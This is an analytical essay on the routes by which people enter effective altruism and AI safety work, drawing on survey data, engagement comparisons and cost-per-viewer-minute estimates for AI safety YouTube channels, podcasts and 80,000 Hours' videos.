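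The gap in personal contact is probably real, since *EA Survey 2022* also found that 30.2% of women and non-binary respondents named a personal contact, compared with 18.4% of men. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, because comparing about 20 sources at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one spurious difference on average, even if men and women had come in by the same routes.

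Men and women also differ in which 80,000 Hours programmes they find helpful. When the 2024 survey asked what had helped people do good in the past year, 15.3% of men and 10% of women named the podcast, while 8.1% of men and 17.6% of women named the job board. So Sam Harris can't be the only reason that podcasts do better among men.

Harris's podcast has an especially male following within effective altruism. In the discussion of *EA Survey 2022*, the survey team reported that 125 men and 19 women had come to the movement through it. That made the group 86.8% men, compared with 66% of the whole sample. The group was also 86% White, compared with 78% of the whole sample. Its median age was 28, close to the overall median of 29.

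The survey covers only people who joined, so it can't show whether women found Harris's show less persuasive. If 87% of his listeners are men, the show worked equally well on both sexes, but if only half are, it worked much better on men.

These differences are another reason to watch 80,000 Hours' turn towards AI, since it is the largest route that brings in disproportionate numbers of both women and people who aren't White. In the discussion of the 2024 results, one commenter imagined somebody searching for "ethical career", finding almost everything was about AI, and leaving. That person might have suited a job in animal advocacy, or come round to AI safety later. An 80,000 Hours staff member guessed that its contribution to the movement's growth would fall at least slightly. David Moss, who works on the survey, expected the number of people first hearing of effective altruism from 80,000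 Hours to drop by less than 30% by the next survey.

### Why the most involved people credit personal contact

The EA Survey asks people to rate their own engagement on a five-point scale, and the survey team counts the top two levels as highly engaged. In 2024, highly engaged respondents gave much more credit to personal contact than other respondents did.

| Important for getting involved | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
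|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Personal contact | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| EA group | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| Book | 36.1% | 18.3% |
| EA Global conference | 24.9% | 3.3% |
| Podcast | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| GiveWell | 30.9% | 38.2% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 20.6% | 31.0% |

Knowing people in the movement may make someone more committed. Jonas argued with Hanna for most of a winter, something a podcast host would not have done. But Hanna may have kept arguing because she was already interested, and committed people go to the meetings and conferences where they get to know others. In 2019, about 61% of respondents at the top level of engagement had more than ten people in the movement whom they could ask for help or advice, compared with 14% at the next level down and under 2% below that. These figures don't show whether the commitment or the contacts came first. Highly engaged people also credit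 books about twice as much as less engaged people do, so the pattern isn't limited to personal contact.

Newer members have also had less time to become committed or make friends. In 2022, people who had come through podcasts had been involved for an average of 2.6 years, compared with 4.8 years for those who had come through TED talks. In 2020, Rethink Priorities found that podcasts were a more common starting point among less engaged people and TED talks among the highly engaged, as one would expect if engagement grows with time. By 2024, podcasts were no longer among the sources with a reported difference in engagement. Perhaps the people Harris recruited in 2020 had become more engaged, or the less committed ones had left.

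In the 2020 data, people who had come through personal contact still tended to be more engaged than average after the survey team allowed for age and years of involvement.

How people first heard about the movement is a better test of whether personal contact leads to commitment, because people who make friends in the movement after becoming committed still can't change who first told them about it. Among highly engaged people, 19.9% had first heard from a personal contact, compared with 15.6% of the others. That gap is about 4 percentage points, whereas it was 34 when people chose everything that had mattered. First hearing from a personal contact therefore seems to make a modest difference at most. The rest of the 34-point gap comes from what happens later, when contact and commitment can each increase the other.

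Moss found no strong relationship between active outreach and engagement, although a reader of the 2024 results had expected people who sought out the movement themselves to be the most engaged. Moss suggested that two effects might offset each other: people who pick up a book unprompted probably lean towards the ideas already, while student groups recruit people who are less inclined that way but do more to keep them.

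Another objection is that the comparison is circular. The engagement scale gives examples of each level, including attending an EA Global conference for the fourth. In the discussion of *EA Survey 2022*, a commenter asked whether people who had attended the conference were rating themselves as highly engaged because of it. If so, they would also be more likely to credit the conference because they had been there.

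The survey team replied that attending a conference isn't the same as calling it important. In the 2020 data, around 45% of highly engaged people had not attended EA Global, and 31.6% of those who had attended were not highly engaged. The scale lists going regularly to a local group as an example of moderate engagement, which the team counts as low, yet highly engaged people gave groups far more credit than less engaged people did. Subscribing to the 80,000 Hours podcast is an example at the same level, but podcasts showed no comparable gap. The examples don't mention knowing people in the movement, which had one of the largest gaps. The team predicted that removing the examples would leave the results much the same.

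That deals fairly well with the wording, but the question is about engagement with effective altruism "and the effective altruism community", and it is hard to be heavily involved in a community without meeting its members. An engineer who read Bostrom, joined a company's safety team and never met an effective altruist would count as barely engaged. The scale has some connection with careers. In 2024, 42.4% of highly engaged people said their main way of doing good was full-time work on a cause, compared with 11.7% of the rest, who were more likely to give money. Even so, what makes people more involved in the movement may differ from what gets them a job in AI safety.

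### Hearing of the ideas younger

Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey first heard of the ideas at a median age of 20, but on average they thought 16 would have been best, Rose reports. Many wished they had known before university, because they would have studied something else. The figure of 16 is approximate because people answered in their own words. Three people said they should have heard at birth, while "in high school" was counted as 16 and "the earlier the better" as 12.

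Only five respondents wished they had heard of the ideas later. Three of them had heard by 18, and they made up about 6% of the respondents who had heard by that age. But everyone who answered had gone on to take the ideas seriously, and a 16-year-old who found them cold or frightening and lost interest would not have been invited to take the survey. Respondents may also remember their younger selves as readier for the ideas than they were. In the 2020 EA Survey, engagement was highest among people who had got involved at about 20, and lower among those who had started younger or older. This is a mild reason to doubt that 16 is better, though people can hear of the ideas years before they get involved.

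Teenagers themselves describe rather different routes. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023) covers 63 people aged 15 to 18 who already knew the term "effective altruism" when they won places on programmes in the UK. Jamie Harris ran the programmes under the name Leaf and advertised them without discussing effective altruism on their main pages. Harris sorted the teenagers' written answers in two ways.

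| Source | Main or first source | Any mention |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf itself | 14 | 18 |
| Non-Trivial, another programme for teenagers | 7 | 8 |
| School class or teacher | 5 | 9 |
| Peter Singer | 4 | 6 |
| Friend | 3 | 13 |
| YouTube or TED talk | 3 | 8 |
| 80,000 Hours | 1 | 3 |

Leaf ranks first mostly because the people asked were its own participants. Counting every mention moves friends from near the bottom to second place, so the sorting method matters as much here as it did in Rose's life stories. Of the 63 respondents, 13 gave no usable main source, often because they seemed to have misunderstood the question.

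Podcasts have no row in the teenagers' full results. This could partly reflect the applicants' sex and ethnicity rather than their age, since among adults, women and people who aren't White name podcasts less often. Among new applicants to the two programmes, only 40% and 27% were male, and 28% and 50% were White.

Moss commented that 63 people is a very small sample, so if seven of them named a source, its true share in a larger group could be from about 5% to 21%. He also mentioned several surveys of people outside the movement, including one of American students in which education was the most common way of hearing about effective altruism. That result makes Leaf's finding about schools more believable. Only about 3% of EA Survey respondents name a course, perhaps because many people who hear of the movement in class never join it.

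### Dislike and harm

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey also asked people how they felt about each of the 34 influences on its list, and encouraged criticism even if it was based only on a gut feeling. Rose found that negative answers were more common for items from the rationalist community around LessWrong, though some of those items still had a fairly high net influence.

An invented example shows how an item can be both influential and disliked. Suppose 20 people say an essay helped them a lot and 10 say it hindered them. On Open Philanthropy's scale it gets

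$$20 \times 10 - 10 \times 3 = 170$$

points, although a third of the answers are negative. A newsletter that slightly helped 50 people and annoyed nobody gets 50 points. Someone choosing what to fund might prefer the essay, while someone choosing what to send to every new student might prefer the newsletter.

The pattern had exceptions. Ten of the 34 items counted as rationalist, and some of them were well liked. For one item outside that group, only 17% of those who weren't neutral felt positive. Open Philanthropy didn't publish these scores item by item, so readers can't tell whether the dislike was for Yudkowsky's writing, the LessWrong forum or something else. Reports of being hindered were rarer than reports of dislike. For all but a few items, negative answers made up less than a tenth of the points.

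In the 2020 EA Survey, the most common negative influences on people's involvement in effective altruism were also the most common positive ones. Rethink Priorities found that 13.2% of respondents said personal contact had harmed their involvement and 9.6% said the same of 80,000 Hours, while 57.5% chose none of the listed factors. Personal contact and 80,000 Hours most likely ranked high on both lists because more people had come across them. Highly engaged people were more likely than others to report harm from personal contact and LessWrong, and they had probably had more exposure to both. Personal contact may also have stronger effects, good or bad, since people can turn off a podcast they dislike more easily than they can avoid a colleague.

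People also avoid things they expect to dislike, so someone who dislikes three-hour interviews doesn't listen to them and has no complaint to report. A show could have almost no critics among its listeners and still be unpopular with students who had to hear it for a course.

### Those who went away

Complaints in these surveys come from people who were annoyed but stayed. Suppose a novel and a textbook each persuade 50 readers and annoy another 30. The 30 annoyed by the novel want nothing more to do with the subject, while the 30 annoyed by the textbook stay because they already have friends in the field. A survey of the field would find 50 people in favour of each book but critics only of the textbook, so the novel would look better because its critics weren't there to be surveyed.

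The negative answers about rationalist items are therefore poor evidence that those items put off more people than others do, because the answers come only from people who disliked the items and stayed. Many items on Open Philanthropy's list got no negative answers, but any of them might have put off hundreds of people who weren't invited to the survey. The figures on sex and race have the same problem, because a route that brings in few women may have reached few, or may have reached many and put them off.

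Studies that begin with readers or listeners can find some of these people. One reader in the TikTok book giveaway became more sceptical of people doing good, and some people in AI Impacts' main poll lowered their estimate of the risk. Neither study followed people long enough to find out whether anyone had turned away from a career they would otherwise have chosen.

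## What an hour of attention costs and what it is worth

A donor choosing between a YouTube channel and a student group would ideally compare how much each spends per career it changes. Nobody has calculated this for a video, so funders and video makers have mostly compared the cost of getting someone to watch.

### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

In September 2025 Abramovitch and Austin ranked ten AI safety channels and podcasts by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar. They calculated the minutes like this and then divided by cost:

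$$\text{QAVM} = \text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

Where creators sent no data, Abramovitch took view counts and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watched a third of each one. Costs include everyone's time at a market salary, even if they worked unpaid, minus any income from advertisements and sponsors.

The three Qs are judgements. $Q_a$, the quality of the audience, is 1 for someone picked at random from the world and higher for someone with more influence, more money or a big career decision ahead. $Q_f$, fidelity, is how important the message is and how well it comes across. An average minute of a Robert Miles video scores 1, and a video scores 0.5 if you would trade two minutes of it for one of his. $Q_m$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far you agree with the message. If you most want viewers to take up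 careers in AI safety, and care half as much about a pause in AI development, a video calling for a pause scores 0.5.

People can disagree about $Q_m$ even when a video leads to careers. In the discussion of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, one viewer reported following the AI 2027 video's link to careers and finding that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The viewer thought safety work at such companies had often helped them ship products and advance capabilities. Anyone who agrees might prefer that fewer people follow the link.

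Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's channel for about 31.6 million minutes, at a cost of about $1 million. He gave the audience a quality of 12, and Miles's videos 1 for both fidelity and alignment:

$$\frac{31.6\text{ million} \times 12 \times 1 \times 1}{\$1\text{ million}} \approx 379 \text{ QAVM per dollar}$$

Rational Animations got 4 for audience quality. If Miles had also got a 4, he would score 126 QAVM per dollar. Abramovitch and Austin thought good channels produced about 150 to 300, so changing this one rating would move Miles from above that range to below it.

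Abramovitch chose 12 partly because so many people had named Miles in his informal poll. He also argued that the average American earns about seven times the world average, and that Miles's viewers are unusually technical. Income seems a poor guide to who will become a safety researcher, because students like Hanna earn very little.

The other inputs were uncertain too. Miles's own viewing figures come to 46.4 million minutes for his channel and roughly 97 million for Computerphile, and he said his grants totaled only about $300,000.

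| Minutes watched | Cost | Audience quality | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million | $1 million | 4 | 126 |
| 31.6 million | $1 million | 12 | 379 |
| 46.4 million | $1 million | 12 | 557 |
| 46.4 million | $300,000 | 12 | 1,856 |
| 143.7 million, with Computerphile | $300,000 | 12 | 5,747 |

Austin Chen, the second author, explained that the $1 million was meant to include what Miles could have earned elsewhere. That is reasonable for estimating the true cost of the videos, though a donor may care more about the $300,000. The score in the last row is too high because it includes the audience Computerphile built but none of what Computerphile spent. Even without that row, the highest score is about 15 times the lowest.

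Abramovitch and Chen compared their range with other ways to buy attention. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about ten minutes per dollar. Promoting a video on YouTube or running a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about eight. The Super Bowl figure rises to 24 if each viewer counts three times because most are American. Good channels look far better than any of these, but some of the gap comes from the quality multipliers, which the wage and YouTube figures don't include. Chen was more confident in the ranking of the channels than in what one QAVM is worth.

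Both authors had some stake in the answer. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety videos among other projects, and Abramovitch chooses some of its grants. Manifund was also considering running a fellowship for video makers at a venue called Mox. Mox later advertised such a fellowship by saying that a dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes, which it called "remarkable efficiency". Abramovitch had been more cautious, writing that the estimates shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.

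### Disputes over the data

Trazzi, who also posts AI safety clips on TikTok, objected most strongly. He said the estimate of his audience's viewing time was about ten times too low, and that his clips had cost $8,000, not $24,000. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389.

Abramovitch refused to lower the cost. Trazzi had asked Manifund for $2,000 a week and had been posting for 13 weeks, so Abramovitch put it at $26,000, even though Trazzi had done most of that work before the grant. Otherwise, he argued, anyone could improve their score by not paying themselves for a while. With Trazzi's viewing time and Abramovitch's cost, the score would be about 120, well below what Trazzi calculated but almost seven times the published figure.

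Trazzi also thought the ranking overrated podcasts. Viewers of his own most popular interviews watched 12% of the length on average, about a third of what Abramovitch had assumed. The ranking credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but Trazzi found that the podcast itself had only about 1 million. Three short films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war accounted for about 12 million of the rest. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used figures for the whole channel and said he was waiting for the institute's data.

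Some podcasts also pay to promote their episodes. Abramovitch said that the costs already included these payments, and that some people might see a video they would otherwise have missed. But Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said he would be "pretty shocked" if people reached by advertisements were as good an audience as people who had chosen to watch. Chen agreed that viewers reached by advertisements would usually be less engaged.

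Subtracting income from costs causes a different problem. Abramovitch and Austin estimated that *The Cognitive Revolution* had cost $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so they divided by the remaining $250,000. If it had earned $740,000, the same episodes would have scored 25 times as high, and if it had broken even, the score would have been infinite. Abramovitch acknowledged that the show "somewhat breaks" his formula. A profitable show may not need donations, so a very high score is a weak reason to fund it.

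The ranking averages past results, but a donor also needs to know what the next dollar will do, as Abramovitch and Austin said. The score for AI in Context depended on a single hit, and its next video cost slightly more and did much worse. Michael Dickens, a commenter, suggested trusting a channel's average more when it has made many videos, as Miles has.

Liron, the host of Doom Debates, had the opposite complaint, that judging a young channel on its first year would make people miss good early investments. Abramovitch didn't want to include predicted growth, because every creator could argue that their channel was about to grow quickly. Jamie Harris pointed out that anyone assessing YouTube videos in general should also count channels that collapsed or never found an audience. The ranking includes none of these, so 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar is probably far too optimistic for someone starting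 a new channel.

### Short clips and long videos

Abramovitch and Austin found that videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than short clips or long podcasts. Jeff Kaufman doubted that the data could show this about short clips, because the formula gives the hundredth minute a person watches the same weight as the first. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, but the formula scores the hour slightly higher, at 240 million minutes against 200 million.

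Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but he was fairly confident he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour. That is 300 to 360 million minutes, so even he seemed to want at least 50% more viewing time before he was confident the long video was better.

Dickens recalculated the ranking by views per dollar, and then by a combined score that gave equal weight to views and minutes. He used the original data and left out the quality judgements. These are six of his ten results:

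| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| *The Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 1.02 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |

The clips ranked first on views by a wide margin but fifth on the combined score. AI in Context and Species did well on both, so their high ranking doesn't depend much on how you value a minute of viewing.

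Spartz, who runs Species, suggested looking at what advertisers pay. His 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his ten-minute video about $4, so four times the length earned less than twice as much per view. He also said advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip, because people who make only short clips struggle to get viewers to buy or join anything. Advertisers want sales, which need much less commitment than a career, but they have a financial reason to find out whether viewers act.

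Trazzi's most popular clip had 1.4 million views, and about 11,000 people followed his account afterwards, equal to 0.8% of the views. Matt Brooks, another commenter, thought that hardly anyone acts because of a single video of any length, and that a clip is useful because the platform then shows the viewer more videos on the subject. That is plausible, and if he is right, someone who later joined the field would probably credit a longer video or a podcast. Trazzi has met "quite a few people" in training programmes or at AI safety organisations who told him they discovered AI safety through his long interviews. He reports nothing similar for the clips, but they were only a few months old.

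Clips can be cheap for a funder who only wants views. Trazzi estimated in his Manifund application, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*, that they would cost about $4 per thousand views in the best case, compared with $5 to $15 for TikTok advertisements.

### Minutes or actions

Another commenter, lilly, questioned using minutes of viewing as the unit, arguing that a minute of viewing matters only if it leads to something else, while a year of healthy life is good in its own right. She compared it to counting bed nets handed out instead of malaria cases prevented.

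In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) proposed measuring the share of views that lead to an action instead of minutes watched. In May 2025 the channel Siliconversations released a video asking people to email their political representatives through a tool made by ControlAI, a campaign group. The video led to over 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. Trazzi understood from people at ControlAI and Rational Animations that a joint video with 1.4 million views had led to many fewer emails. He attributed the difference to the whole Siliconversations video being about sending the email.

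This is better evidence than viewing time for someone who wants emails sent. But sending one took 17 seconds, according to the video, while a career in AI safety can take years of study, so a channel that is good at prompting emails might be useless for starting careers. Trazzi similarly noted that some videos may be only the first step in a career change that takes years. He suggested comparing videos with the same purpose, such as introducing newcomers or explaining technical ideas. He also proposed multipliers for how neglected and how original a video is, which would add two judgements to a formula that already has three.

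A film can get a lot of viewing time per dollar without leading people into AI safety careers. William Kiely estimated that the short film *Writing Doom* had produced 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. He didn't expect it to create AI safety researchers, but thought it had probably made the public more willing to take the risk from AI seriously.

Surveys can measure results a little more directly than viewing figures can. Otto, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mostly through newspapers and magazines, said that about 22% of people in its surveys changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and kept their new view. Multiplying this by readership, he estimated that 1.8 million people had changed their minds, though he thought his readership figures might be too high. Nobody asked respondents whether they had considered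 working on the problem.

### What AI in Context cost

80,000 Hours measures its audience in engagement hours, each of which is an hour that one person spends reading, listening to or watching its content. The video team put the cost of its first two long videos at $0.11 and $0.39 per engagement hour, including staff time.

The $0.11 comes from dividing about $160,000 by 1.4 million hours. Floyd had given Abramovitch a lower total for the same video, $126,000, which would make it $0.09. Both totals include about $50,000 in direct costs, so the difference comes from the value placed on staff time. If both are based on the roughly 450 hours the team later estimated, the lower total implies about $170 an hour and the higher about $240. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about what the viewing is worth.

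The team thought an hour of video was worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. This is what each end of that range implies:

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per equivalent website hour, at 1/3 | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| Cost per equivalent website hour, at 1/300 | $33 | $117 |
| Total equivalent website hours, at 1/3 | 467,000 | 140,000 |
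| Total equivalent website hours, at 1/300 | 4,700 | 1,400 |

The AI 2027 video was worth between about 11 days and almost three years of everything on the website, at the site's 2024 level of use.

The team said that even at 1/300, the cost was towards the lower end for programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours review divided the organisation's total spending by its engagement hours and got $18.0 per hour for 2024, up from $14.9 in 2022. That overstates the cost of an hour of reading, because the spending also paid for advice calls and the job board, whose users' time isn't counted. If we still use $18 as a rough standard, the AI 2027 video matches it if an hour of video is worth 1/164 of an average engagement hour, and the MechaHitler video matches it at 1/46. Both fractions are within the team's range, so we can't tell from its estimate whether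 either video was more cost-effective than the rest of its work.

The cost per hour will also have fallen a little since then, because both videos have kept gaining views.

### When reach didn't bring in the right people

The best evidence that reaching many people does not necessarily lead many of them into careers in the field comes from 80,000 Hours' paid marketing. The organization spent $4.8 million, mostly on social media advertisements and payments to YouTubers, and reached hundreds of millions of people. For most of that time, the results met or beat expectations. But an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 showed that the marketing was bringing in too few promising users for the money, and 80,000 Hours decided to cut its marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

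80,000 Hours found that its advertisements cost too much for what they achieved, though they may still have changed some careers. The finding is more believable because 80,000 Hours had chosen to spend the money and so had reasons to want a better result. But it didn't publish the analysis, so outsiders can't see how many promising users the advertisements brought in or what each one cost. Much of the spending was also recent, and people take years to change their plans.

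80,000 Hours reported that its newsletter grew more slowly and its website had fewer visits in the second half of 2025, mainly because it had cut spending on finding subscribers. If the analysis was right, career changes should fall by much less than visits did, but it is too early to check. However, 80,000 Hours was building up a small team for paid marketing at the end of 2025.

In *How to Improve EA's Presence on YouTube*, Brobin (2026) dropped a proposal to sponsor other people's channels because of this finding. When asked whether YouTube turns viewers into highly engaged effective altruists who wouldn't have become so otherwise, he said he had found no data.

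The advertising result is a reason for caution about AI in Context, but it doesn't show that the videos fail to change careers. An advertisement interrupts people who came for something else, while someone who watches Floyd for ten minutes has at least chosen to keep watching. But 80,000 Hours planned to put more effort into unpaid content, starting with video, before it knew whether its videos changed careers. The early evidence for the videos was mostly their reach, and the advertisements' reach had also looked good.

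### Evaluations in 2026

Newer projects still mostly report views. Chen co-founded the Frame Fellowship, which trained 11 video makers and other communicators in San Francisco from January to March 2026. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by his co-founder, reports over 260 pieces of content, more than 7 million estimated views, and further funding or contracts for 60% of the fellows. It doesn't give the programme's cost. The funding and contracts are the closest thing to a career result, but they went to the fellows rather than their audience. The co-founder also describes turning down a six-figure consulting job and moving to the Bay Area to work on AI safety after coming across a written report, AI 2027.

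In July 2026, nearly 60 people spent a month in Berkeley at a bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, where they had to post a short video every day. In Transformer's article of the same name, *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, one organiser said he hoped for more views per dollar than advertising would have delivered. Judging by 80,000 Hours' experience with advertisements, that isn't a demanding standard. Fellows could also post about anything they liked, so a count of views per dollar would include videos such as the most viewed one on the programme's feed, a joke about texting an ex-boyfriend. The organisers hadn't finished a full evaluation when the article came out.

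Neither programme has published a cost per career change, nor has 80,000 Hours for its videos, but older figures give a rough idea of what a video would have to achieve. In 2022, 266 people met 80,000 Hours' test for a changed career, and it spent $6.66 million that year, or about $25,000 per change. Some of those changes probably came from earlier work. Including its earlier spending since 2020 brings the total to $13.2 million, or about $50,000 per change. The $160,000 AI 2027 video would have to cause between three and seven such changes to match the organisation's overall cost per change, or one for every 1.4 to 2.8 million views. The $4.8 million of paid marketing would have needed to cause about 100 to 190.

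These targets could easily be too low, because the 266 includes only people who answered a survey. If the survey missed two-thirds of the changes, the video would need 10 to 19 changes. Many of the 266 also went into work other than AI safety, and some might have changed career anyway. Still, it is not unreasonable to hope for a few career changes among so many viewers.

Some of the data needed to link videos to career changes may already exist. Miles recently made a career advice video that links to 80,000 Hours' advice calls, and Trazzi suggested that 80,000 Hours check whether its traffic rose afterwards. 80,000 Hours could also check the traffic from links under its own videos, then find out how many of the people who clicked applied for a call, took one and changed jobs.
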